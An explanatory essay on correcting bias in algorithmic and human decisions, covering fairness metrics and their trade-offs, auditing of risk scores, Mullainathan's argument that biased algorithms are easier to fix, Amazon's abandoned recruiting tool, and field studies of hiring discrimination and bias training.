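# Correcting biased algorithms and biased human decisions, and combining the two

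## How people and software share decisions, and how bias is measured

Algorithmic decision support is the use of software to score, rank or recommend when an institution decides about a person. Courts use it to choose whom to release before trial, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, welfare offices to select applications for investigation, and employers to sort job applicants. Usually an official, doctor or manager makes the final decision. Bias can come from that person or from the software, which often learns from records of what people did before. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has argued that the software is easier to correct. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* says more cautiously that this may hold "in some cases". Much depends on where in the process the software is used and how bias is defined.

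### Where a score enters

A decision pipeline is the sequence of steps, by people and software, that leads from a case file to a decision. For example, a person applying for a welfare benefit fills in a form, a clerk enters it in a database, and the office adds what it already holds about the household. Software turns some of these data into a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person. Here the outcome might be a serious error in the application. A caseworker looks at the file, perhaps asks for bank statements, and grants or refuses the benefit. People shape the pipeline long before the caseworker opens the file, by choosing which data to record, which past cases the software learns from, and what score counts as high.

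The score can serve as advice to a caseworker, who sees it beside the file and then decides. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) draws this as a straight chain from data to algorithm to recommendation to human to decision, and notes that the human may have private information the algorithm lacks, such as what an applicant explained at the counter. HART, a tool that the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017, officially worked this way. It sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers decided on custody or rehabilitation.

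A score can also set a default, so that the recommended outcome takes effect if the caseworker does nothing. A caseworker who makes a different decision overrides the software. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that overrides are useful for finding bias because, if the office keeps proper records, an outsider can see exactly where the human and the algorithm disagreed.

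A score can also serve as a filter before human review. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on software for auditing bias, describes the usual version in public policy. An office can act on only so many cases, so it ranks everyone by score and takes the top of the list. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office ran a "visa streaming" tool that put applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave the riskier files more scrutiny. The Home Office defended the tool by saying that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). Some filters go further and close the file for everyone who passes. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the system issues the authorisation automatically if it finds nothing suspicious, and an official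 handles the rest. Human review can then catch travellers the system wrongly stopped but not those it wrongly cleared, because nobody looks at their files.

Finally, the score can itself be the decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so whether the restriction applies depends on what counts as human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely signs off on it without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision when it plays a "determining role" in a bank's refusal to lend,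 even though the bank formally makes that refusal.

Human oversight means that a person can check, change or reject the software's output before it takes effect. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can reduce this oversight to a formality. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), borrows the term "quasi-automation" for the result. An organisation chart therefore does not show which form of decision-sharing an office really uses. Shared decisions are meant to achieve complementarity, where a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) is one of several attempts to work out formally when a design can achieve this.

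### Three things called bias

People who call a decision biased may mean that someone treated two applicants with equal files differently. US law calls this disparate treatment. The natural test is to change only the applicant's sex or ethnicity in the file and see whether the decision changes. Software can pass this test and still disadvantage a group, because it can use a postcode or school as a proxy for sex or ethnicity.

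They may instead mean that the process makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Confirming or refuting this requires looking at many files.

People may also call an algorithm biased because its score measures the wrong thing. A model learns to predict a label, the outcome recorded in its training data, and the label is often only a stand-in for what the institution cares about. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that want to check their own algorithms, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call the label the actual target and what it stands in for the ideal target. For example, criminal justice data contain arrests and convictions but not criminality, and finance data contain income but not creditworthiness. Label bias arises when the label measures the ideal target less accurately for one group than for another.

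These meanings can conflict. In an example from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, a university admits students partly on teachers' letters, and teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils than those pupils deserve. Black applicants are then abler, on average, than other applicants with identical files. An algorithm given each applicant's race can learn that Black students do better than their letters suggest and adjust for the difference. This would correct a faulty measurement by treating equal files unequally, which is often what discrimination law is meant to prevent.

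### Measuring errors in two groups

The second meaning requires a numerical example, for which the counts here are invented. The welfare office scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, flags those with high scores, and later learns whether each applicant was classified correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious error, flagged (true positive) | 400 | 160 |
| Serious error, not flagged (false negative) | 100 | 40 |
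| No serious error, flagged (false positive) | 100 | 40 |
| No serious error, not flagged (true negative) | 400 | 760 |

Half of group A's applications contain a serious error, compared with a fifth of group B's. These shares are the groups' base rates. Three common measures of bias start with the number of false positives and differ only in what they divide it by. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of a journalistic investigation, presents all three side by side.

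- The **false positive rate** is the share of people who should not be flagged but are. In group A it is 100 out of 500, or 20%. In group B it is 40 out of 800, or 5%.
- The **false positive share** divides by the whole group. It comes to 100 out of 1,000 in group A, or 10%, and 4% in group B.
- The **false discovery rate** divides by the number of flagged people. It is 100 out of 500 in group A and 40 out of 200 in group B, so 20% in both.

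An honest applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to be investigated needlessly as an honest applicant from group B. Yet a caseworker who opens a flagged file has the same chance of finding nothing, whichever group it comes from. Either fact can be used to judge whether the score is fair. The best-known dispute over a risk score involved the same two measures. The score, COMPAS, estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected to its unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equality of false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

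### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate, and FNR for the false negative rate, which is the share of true cases that the score misses. Then, in a slightly rearranged form of her equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

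The table shows where this comes from. Group A has 500 faulty applications, and the score catches 80% of them, or 400. One flag in five is wrong, so there are also 100 wrong flags. These fall on 500 honest applicants, giving an FPR of 20%. In group B, the same steps give 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, but there are 800 honest applicants, so the FPR is 5%. If FDR and FNR are the same in both groups and p is not, FPR must differ, unless the score produces no false positives or catches no faulty applications.

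Suppose the office now tries to lower group A's false positive rate to 5%. It could find an improvement that removes 75 of the wrong flags and keeps all the correct ones, though any real repair would probably do worse. Or it could crudely cancel three out of every four flags in group A at random.

| | Group B | Group A, original | Group A, 75 wrong flags removed | Group A, three in four flags cancelled |
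|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 50% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| False positive share | 4% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

After the ideal repair, a flag on a group B applicant is more than three times as likely to be wrong as a flag on a group A applicant, which gives group B a new grievance. Random cancellation keeps the false discovery rates equal but leaves four-fifths of group A's errors uncorrected. The false positive share equals the false positive rate times (1 − p), so groups with different base rates can match on both measures only if nobody is wrongly flagged.

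Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that narrowing the gap in false positive rates will invariably widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the shares flagged, or both. But in the last column, the gap in false positive rates closes while the false discovery rates stay equal and the shares flagged move closer together. The harm is in the missed cases. The arithmetic rules out only equality on every measure at once.

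Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that have no cut-off. They required that a score of, say, 30% mean a 30% chance of the outcome in each group, and that average scores be equal across groups both for people who have the outcome and for people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so caseworkers who estimate risks by hand face the same limits, and the conflict alone is no reason to prefer people to software.

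The choice of measure depends on how being flagged affects a person. Saleiro and colleagues advise looking at false positives when the intervention can hurt, as a fraud investigation can, and at false negatives when it helps, as with housing assistance. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, object to equalising error rates at all. They argue that the right threshold for cancer screening is the level of risk at which the benefit of a scan just outweighs its drawbacks. If risk is distributed differently in different groups, equal error rates require a different threshold for each group, so some people get scans that on balance harm them and others miss scans that would help. The argument is persuasive where the benefits and drawbacks fall on the same person and the risk estimates are accurate. It applies less well to fraud investigations,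 because an honest applicant gains nothing from being investigated.

All of this assumed that the office learns the truth about every file. If it investigates only flagged applications, it never finds out how many errors the others contain. It can then compute the false discovery rate from its own records, but not the false positive rate. This is called the selective labels problem, which arises when outcomes are seen only for people who received a certain decision.

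Label bias does more damage because the table looks complete. Suppose caseworkers judged group A more harshly, and 100 of its 400 recorded true positives contained no serious error. The table would still show a false positive rate and a false discovery rate of 20% for group A, but the real false positive rate would be 200 out of 600, or 33%, and the real false discovery rate would be 40%.

### The four parts of correcting a bias

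Fixing a biased decision means finding the bias (detection), locating its cause (diagnosis), removing the bias (repair) and keeping it from returning during use (persistence). People and software can differ at each step.

An auditor with access to software can test it for bias by running it on thousands of altered files and counting errors by group. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision with a different applicant, and managers may not know their own reasons. Past decisions provide limited evidence. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a firm that made ten hires in five years and can point to twenty plausibly relevant qualifications, which makes it impossible to say whether two candidates were similarly qualified. They say that software is easier to check only if someone has stored the model and its training data and lets others examine them, and that without such safeguards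 discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

The same article diagnoses bias by separating the algorithm that scores people from the procedure that built it. A gap between groups can come from the builders' choice of outcome, data, or training method, and it can also reflect disadvantages that arose outside the process. An investigator can examine the builders' choices one by one, but can't break a human decision into parts this way. Obermeyer and colleagues warn, however, that routine accuracy checks never reveal a badly chosen outcome, since the model may predict it very well for every group, so a person has to say what the score should predict.

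An organization can address bias in a model by training it to predict a different label, using better data, changing its threshold or withdrawing it from use. It can address bias in human decisions by training staff, giving them new instructions, setting a fixed procedure or removing information from the files they see. A change to a model applies to every later case it scores, while an instruction works only as far as each staff member follows it. Some models, however, cannot be corrected until someone collects new data.

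It is easy to forget that corrections have to be maintained indefinitely. Staff leave and old habits return. A model stays the same while the applicants change, which is one reason Saleiro and colleagues call for periodic audits after deployment. When people and a model share a decision, each can also undo corrections made to the other. Suppose the office repairs its score so that it wrongly flags 40 people in each group, and caseworkers then cancel 30 of the wrong flags in group B but only 10 in group A. An audit of the score would find equal false positive shares, even though 30 people in group A and 10 in group B were investigated needlessly.

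## The argument that biased algorithms are easier to correct

In a newspaper article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared two studies he had worked on. One was an experiment with fictitious résumés that exposed racial bias among hiring managers. The other found racial bias in a score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. He argued that the bias in the score was easier to find and remove than the bias among hiring managers.

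The résumé experiment took months, because the researchers had to invent applicants, answer real advertisements and wait for employers to call. They couldn't just ask a manager what he would have done with the same résumé under another name, because he might lie or not know. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present but insisted, however they were asked, that the others had made no difference. An auditor can enter a person's file into a model, change one fact and compare the two scores. The auditor can repeat this hundreds of thousands of times without relying on an explanation made up afterwards.

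The two cases also differed in how easily the bias could be corrected. The experiment showed bias across employers on average but did not prove that any one firm was at fault, and Mullainathan judged that training against implicit bias has "a modest impact at best". The hospital score had a single manufacturer, and both the researchers and the manufacturer built corrected versions. Mullainathan compared the score to a camera calibrated for white skin, which is easier to fix than a photographer who overlooks people with dark skin.

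Changing one fact is little help in auditing the many models that never receive a person's race. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, point out that a standard audit of such a model will usually find, correctly, that race had no direct effect, even if the scores are skewed against one group. To find that kind of bias, an auditor has to compare scores with outcomes, as the hospital study did. The auditor therefore needs data on what later happened to people as well as access to the model.

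Mullainathan argued that for biased algorithms to be easier to correct, companies would have to store everything that goes into a model, including the data for building and testing it, and a well-funded regulator would need highly trained auditors to examine the records. He wrote in 2019 that the United States had no such regulation. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, Sunstein, Mullainathan and others (2020) also wrote that discrimination would be easier to detect only if the law changed, and warned that the way people were using algorithms could increase the risk of discrimination.

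### What a model's builders leave on record

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues give the fuller version of the argument. They concede that nobody can tell from a model's code what it will do. But an investigator can run the model and examine how people built it.

The screener is the algorithm that scores applicants, and the trainer is the process that produces the screener from past cases. Once people have decided how the trainer works, it produces the screener mechanically. If women score lower, an investigator should therefore look for the reason in the builders' choices of the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training procedure.

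A hiring manager can say that she wants good police officers, but someone building a model has to choose a specific outcome recorded in the data. If it is the number of arrests, the model will favour applicants who resemble officers with many arrests over those who would get on well with residents. A record of this choice can be useful evidence. If a firm chooses punctuality, a measure that happens to disadvantage women, and says that it values punctuality above all, that claim can be checked against its past performance reviews and promotions.

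Bias can also enter through the inputs. An employer might obtain rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but collect no comparable data on two-year colleges. Or it might record which high school each applicant attended but not their marks, so the model can't identify someone who did well at a poor school.

The training procedure includes the choice of past cases. A manager who feels threatened by very competent women might hire only women who interviewed badly. If interviews predict performance, the women in the firm's records will do worse than other female applicants would have done, and a model will learn to underrate women, which is the selective labels problem again. Inconsistent managers do less damage. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) argues that noisy past decisions act as a rough experiment from which a model can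 learn. If the manager occasionally hires a woman who interviewed well, the records at least contain her results. Builders can also fit a model carelessly, or sabotage it. An outsider with the same data and stated outcome can check for this by retraining the model and seeing whether its predictions become much more accurate.

In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues divide a gap in scores among these choices. Let f be an applicant's true productivity and g the firm's measure of it. Let r be the limited description of the applicant that the firm collects, h the rule that the builders would ideally apply to that description, and t the rule that they actually get from their training data. Write D for the average in the advantaged group minus the average in the disadvantaged group. Then:

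D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

Here t∘r means the score from applying t to the description r. Suppose a data-entry firm measures its workers by hours at the desk instead of by how much data they enter, and women, who do more of the childcare, spend fewer hours there. The following numbers are invented, and all averages are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Men | Women | Gap | Added at this step |
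|---|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity (f) | 60 | 58 | 2 | 2, from outside the process |
| Hours at the desk (g) | 63 | 55 | 8 | 6, from the outcome |
| Ideal rule with the inputs collected (h∘r) | 64 | 54 | 10 | 2, from the inputs |
| Score from the trained model (t∘r) | 65 | 52 | 13 | 3, from the training procedure |

The firm should start with the outcome, which accounts for almost half of the gap. Fixing all three choices perfectly would still leave a gap of 2, which the authors call structural disadvantage. Mullainathan's article also concedes that better algorithms won't resolve the deeper inequalities in American society.

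The equation is true by construction, since the terms on the right cancel to leave the left side. Estimating the terms is harder because nobody observes true productivity. The auditor has to substitute a measure believed to be closer to it, such as the amount of data entered, and the firm may dispute that choice. The later terms also depend on the earlier ones, so a new outcome could change how much the inputs and the training contribute. Still, nobody can produce even a disputed version of this table for a manager who says he hired the people who seemed like good workers.

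The method needs a model, a training procedure and data that stay fixed long enough for someone to inspect them. Web search and online advertising systems retrain so often that companies may not keep enough to reconstruct earlier versions. The paper suggests that the law could require these companies to store what is needed too, at a cost.

### Holding human procedures to the same tests

If a welfare office must explain its model's error rates, it seems reasonable to ask for its caseworkers' error rates too. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on algorithms, meaning steps that lead to a result, and that many of these are legislative, judicial and administrative procedures that people carry out. People get tired, forget things, hold prejudices and fall into groupthink, and outsiders often can't see how they reach their decisions. An agency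 should therefore ask whether software would do better than its current procedures. The legal scholar Aziz Huq takes a similar view of individual rights. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he finds no good justification for a right to a human decision and proposes a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Software is not always a better choice than human judgement. Penn Carey Law's summary of *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* lists three preconditions for replacing human judgement: a goal that officials can state precisely, data on a large number of similar cases, and retraining that keeps up with changes in the world. An agency should then test how well the software meets the goal and how it affects both the people it decides about and the wider public. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), Coglianese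 and Lai add that officials need not guarantee perfection, since the existing process is not perfect either.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, describe a related but cruder argument, the "Awful Human Argument", that machines can do better because people decide so badly. They consider it far too optimistic for decisions about human beings. Mullainathan himself, in a 2019 talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, called parole a terrible use for algorithms, although it looks like the decision to release someone before trial. The chance of reoffending is a small part of what a parole board should weigh, and a model that predicts one outcome is suitable only if that outcome captures nearly everything that matters.

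### Access, measures and incentives

In his two studies, Mullainathan tested the employers from outside but had inside access to the hospital score, and in his talk he said that such access to an algorithm is very rare. A vendor has commercial reasons to keep its model secret, and a job applicant may never learn that software scored her. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a law that allowed researchers and journalists to be prosecuted for testing hiring websites for discrimination, as Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*.

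The reply to the worry about trade secrets is that a regulator can inspect records without publishing them, as in finance. After the 2008 crash, US law required firms to record every transaction in a swaps market worth $400 trillion. Such inspection answers the worry, but it means a model is easy to audit only where the law makes it so.

Good records make it possible to audit human decisions too. New York police officers had to fill in a standard form whenever they stopped a pedestrian, and Jung and colleagues used the forms from 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011 to study who was frisked for weapons. They used the first two years of data to estimate how likely a person with given recorded characteristics was to carry a weapon, then compared frisk rates in the other two years among people with the same estimated risk. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage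 points more often than white pedestrians.

Officers found out whether people were armed only if they frisked them, so the risk estimates could be wrong. By the paper's calculation, a large gap would remain even if the estimates were off, on average, by half of the 1.7% rate at which frisks turned up weapons. This is strong evidence of a disparity, and finding it didn't require a model to query. But the forms can't show how a particular officer would have treated the same person if that person had been white.

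The measured size of the bias in these stops also depends on the method. The unadjusted gap was 13 to 14 points, but it fell to 3 or 4 when the researchers compared people who matched on everything officers had recorded. Matching in this way hides part of the disparity, because officers noted items such as "furtive movements" more often for some groups than for others, even though these items did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. A police force could close the smaller gap, declare the problem fixed, and still frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians far more often than their risk would justify.

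A repaired model can face the same dispute, but Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a model at least lets an institution calculate what it would give up under each definition of fairness. They simulated college admissions with data on a national sample of American students, and allowed 14% of those admitted to have a college grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7% of the admitted class when the model could not use race and 19% when it could, because high school results predict college grades differently for Black and white students. These results make the choice clearer but don't settle it, since discrimination law often forbids the use of race.

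Even when people agree on how to correct an algorithm, someone has to be willing to do it. Mullainathan considered whether the fault in the hospital score came from the industry's financial incentives or from a simple misunderstanding of what the model was predicting. The manufacturer's readiness to help persuaded him that misunderstanding was a large part of it. But one cooperative company is weak evidence about the rest, particularly where a biased model saves its owner money. Kleinberg and colleagues add that government agencies often buy models they can't maintain, and that vendors can charge high prices for updates once a model is in place. An agency that doesn't pay keeps using predictions based on old data.

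Storage rules would give owners a stronger reason to act, because a plaintiff could use the records to prove discrimination. Mullainathan said in his talk that if he wanted to discriminate and had to store everything, he would start by avoiding algorithms. This is a weakness in the proposal, because rules that apply only to software make unrecorded human judgement more attractive to the employers that regulators most want to catch.

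A biased algorithm can also harm more people than a biased manager can. People rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but several employers may buy the same model from one vendor, so applicants may face the same bias again. Mullainathan puts the number of people affected by the hospital score at roughly a hundred million. He replies that repairs scale as well, but an update does not help people the model has already turned away. His argument weakens the longer a fault goes unnoticed, which is a reason to test a model on a small scale first. Mullainathan also advises against scaling too fast.

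### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon had full access to its own model and a strong incentive to hire well, but it still gave up on repairing it. Dastin, relying on five people familiar with the project, reports that a team began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

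By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. The people Dastin spoke to said this did not rule out other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

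The doubt was reasonable, because with tens of thousands of terms available, many combinations can indicate an applicant's sex even after the obvious ones are removed. The software also often recommended unqualified people, with results that were almost random, so Amazon might have dropped it even without the gender bias. How much harm the tool did is unclear. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

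Logg (2019) argues in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* that the public was wrong to blame Amazon's models, which had learned from earlier hiring decisions and so exposed what the company's managers had been doing for years. In her view, throwing the tool away was like throwing away a mirror because it shows a bruise. Amazon could have used the findings to improve its own hiring, for example by deleting uninformative words associated with men before managers read the résumés. Mullainathan likewise complains in his talk that the company got rid of the algorithm and kept the hiring process that had produced it.

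This reply depends on what the models were predicting. Logg says they predicted whether someone was hired, and Mullainathan says they predicted how a human would respond to the résumé. Dastin reports only that the models looked for patterns in résumés submitted to the company. If they learned from hiring decisions, a penalty for "women's" is evidence that managers had favoured men, and Amazon should have examined its managers and predicted job performance instead of past choices. If they learned what a typical past applicant looked like, the penalty may show little more than that most applicants were men. Amazon would then have needed different data, and would have learned much less about its managers from the tool.

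### Changing a procedure instead of a mind

An employer can change the procedure its managers follow, for example by editing résumés before managers see them, as Logg suggests. Mullainathan leaves out this option when he compares changing software with changing people's "hearts and minds". In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, that the requirement had little relation to job performance and an unjustified effect on Black workers. Because the rule was explicit, a court could examine its consequences without finding out what any manager believed, and the company could remove it without changing those beliefs.

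Coglianese and Lai's description of procedures as human algorithms covers this case and narrows Mullainathan's claim. Much of what he says in favour of software applies to any written rule, and the sharpest contrast is with unstructured judgement, where, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, implicit bias has its largest effects. Software's remaining advantage is that it applies the new rule every time. People may ignore a procedure or work around it, and some studies suggest that employers barred from asking about criminal records rely more on race. An eye-tracking study cited by Kleinberg and colleagues found that recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé. A new procedure has to change what recruiters do in those six seconds or require a slower review, such as one that uses a fixed scoring sheet.

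## Hiring managers: attempts to correct human bias

Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand ran the résumé experiment behind his comparison. According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to 1,300 job advertisements in the Boston Globe and the Chicago Tribune from July 2001 to May 2002. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively white or African-American name, so the two groups of applicants differed on average only in their names. Employers who called back reached a voice mailbox with a greeting from someone of the matching race and sex.

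*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) found that résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks than those with African-American names. An applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15 (NBER, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*). The gap was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes. Better résumés raised callbacks more for white names, so Black applicants could not easily close the gap by being better qualified.

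### From an average to an employer

Each advertisement received about four résumés, far too few to judge the employer who placed it. Suppose an employer received two résumés with white names and two with African-American names, and called one of the white applicants. Picking one of the four at random would have produced the same result half the time. Most employers called nobody. The average also could reflect anything from slight bias at almost every employer to severe bias at a few.

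To tell these apart, researchers have to apply to the same employer many times. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 84,000 applications to 108 very large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They picked up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent eight applications for most jobs, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. Within 30 days, companies had contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants.

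Even 1,000 applications are too few to measure one company's bias precisely. If a company contacts a quarter of its applicants and its replies are independent, the difference in contact rates between 500 white and 500 Black applicants has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap. Comparing applicants for the same job reduces this error somewhat, but a company with an ordinary amount of bias can still look unbiased, or very biased, by chance.

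Kline and colleagues therefore used the results from all the companies to interpret each one. In the simplest version of their method:

best estimate = w × (gap measured at the company) + (1 − w) × (average gap), where w = V / (V + s²)

Here V is the variance of the true gaps across companies and s is the standard error of the company's own measurement. The true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so V is about 3.6. For a company with a measured gap of 8 points and a hypothetical standard error of 2, w is 0.47 and the best estimate is about 4.9 points. The paper's main estimates adjust extreme results less than this, because a few companies have very large true gaps.

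The most biased fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers also concluded, with some confidence, that 23 particular companies discriminated against Black applicants. They set the false discovery rate at 5%, so they expected at most about one of the 23 to be wrongly identified. These 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts, so a regulator could find much of the discrimination by investigating fewer than a quarter of the companies.

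This partly answers Mullainathan's complaint that an average doesn't show any particular firm to be at fault, and he acknowledged in 2019 that researchers were finding ways around the problem. But the method still can't identify individual managers who discriminate. Black applicants faced discrimination in at least 20% of jobs at the 23 companies, but nobody knows which jobs. The method also measures only the first reply, so it would miss a company that contacted everyone equally and then discriminated at the interview.

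### Which companies had smaller gaps

The best predictor of a small racial gap was central control over callbacks. Kline and colleagues measured this by counting how many different phone numbers a company used to contact applicants, relative to the number of jobs that produced a call. Companies that called from few numbers had much smaller gaps, perhaps because central offices follow rules while local managers use their own judgement. Federal contractors and more profitable companies also had smaller gaps. Having a diversity officer or diversity training did not appear to reduce discrimination, according to HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024).

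Pedulla, Dias and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern by matching another field experiment with a survey of the organisations it had tested. Structural features of an organisation, and some targeted efforts to build connections between workers, were associated with less discrimination against Black applicants. Public statements of commitment and efforts to change individuals were not.

None of this proves that centralising hiring would help, because companies that centralise may differ in other ways. Kline and colleagues found that gaps varied little between the outside vendors whose systems run companies' hiring websites, which makes it less likely that screening software explains the differences between companies. They wrote, in a passage quoted by HR Dive, that "much work remains" to establish which reforms make recruiting fairer.

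### Training people

Many bias trainings assume that people discriminate because of automatic associations that they would reject if they thought about them. Psychologists try to detect these associations with implicit measures, which rely on behaviour, such as how quickly someone sorts words, instead of asking for an opinion. If a person sorts faster when "male" and "career" share a response key than when "female" and "career" do, the psychologist infers that the person associates careers more strongly with men. If the trainings' assumption is right, weakening such associations should make behaviour less biased.

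In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption by combining 492 studies, which had 87,418 participants in total. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study tested side by side. If some studies compare A with B and others compare A with C, their results can be combined to estimate how B compares with C. The researchers expressed effects in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared.

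Procedures that tried directly to weaken an association reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, a typical participant would score lower than about 59% of people who had not taken part. The same kind of procedure changed behaviour by only 0.10 standard deviations, which the paper calls trivial. In the 63 samples with enough data to check, there was no sign that changes in implicit measures had caused changes in behaviour. Six procedures that made people feel threatened had a small to moderate effect on behaviour but almost none on implicit measures.

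Staff scores on an implicit bias test can improve without any change in hiring. An employer that judges its training by those scores may therefore be making the same mistake as someone who trains a model on a poor label.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about long workplace programmes. University students alone made up 82% of the samples, only 3% involved more than one session, and fewer than 7% followed people over time. Many of the studies concerned topics other than prejudice, such as smoking or fear of spiders. The published effects on implicit measures are probably too large, because the most precise studies tended to find smaller effects, and less precise studies with disappointing results seem to be missing.

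*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with employees of a large global organisation. Of 10,983 people invited, 3,016 began an hour-long course. The researchers randomly assigned them either training on stereotypes and how to overcome them, or a course in a similar style on active listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up. The stereotype training included an implicit test with personal feedback and practice in handling workplace situations.

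At the end of the course, people who had taken the stereotype training expressed 0.15 standard deviations more support for women and were more willing to admit that they were as biased as others. They may partly have been giving the answers they thought the organisation wanted. The researchers then measured behaviour through company programmes that had no visible link to the course. Some weeks later, the company invited employees to choose colleagues to mentor over coffee, then to nominate colleagues for recognition, and finally to speak on the phone with a new hire. The training had no clear overall effect on how employees treated women in any of the three programmes.

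The training did change some groups' behaviour. Women in the United States chose more women for the coffee meetings, about one extra for every five women trained, largely because they sought out senior colleagues themselves. Employees from racial minorities nominated more minority colleagues for recognition, while white employees did not. The training therefore had much clearer effects on people from the groups it was meant to help than on those whose bias it was meant to correct. The volunteers were probably more receptive than the average manager, and none of the three behaviours was a hiring decision.

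### A video just before the decision

Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, argue that ordinary training comes too early and is too general. They worked with a telecommunications and engineering company of roughly 100,000 employees. When managers were about to choose whom to interview, the company emailed some of them a link to a seven-minute video in which two senior executives said the company valued diversity. The executives asked managers to judge candidates on skills and to consider which perspectives their team lacked. A second group of managers received a similar video about effective teams that did not mention diversity, and a third group received nothing.

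The researchers randomly assigned managers to the three groups. They analysed all 10,433 vacancies that 3,385 managers opened in the second half of 2022, whether or not the manager had watched the video. The table shows how the diversity video changed the chance that a vacancy led to each outcome, compared with no video. Non-nationals are people from a country other than the one where the job was.

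| | On the shortlist | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | +3.0 points | No statistically clear change |
| A non-national | +2.7 points | +2.1 points |
| A woman who was a non-national | +2.1 points | +1.2 points |

These are large changes for seven minutes of video. Non-nationals, for example, were 20% more likely to be hired. However, the researchers had not planned to analyze non-nationals, and did so because the company could not supply data on race or ethnicity. The video about effective teams had no clear effect, but for most outcomes its results did not differ clearly from those of the other video.

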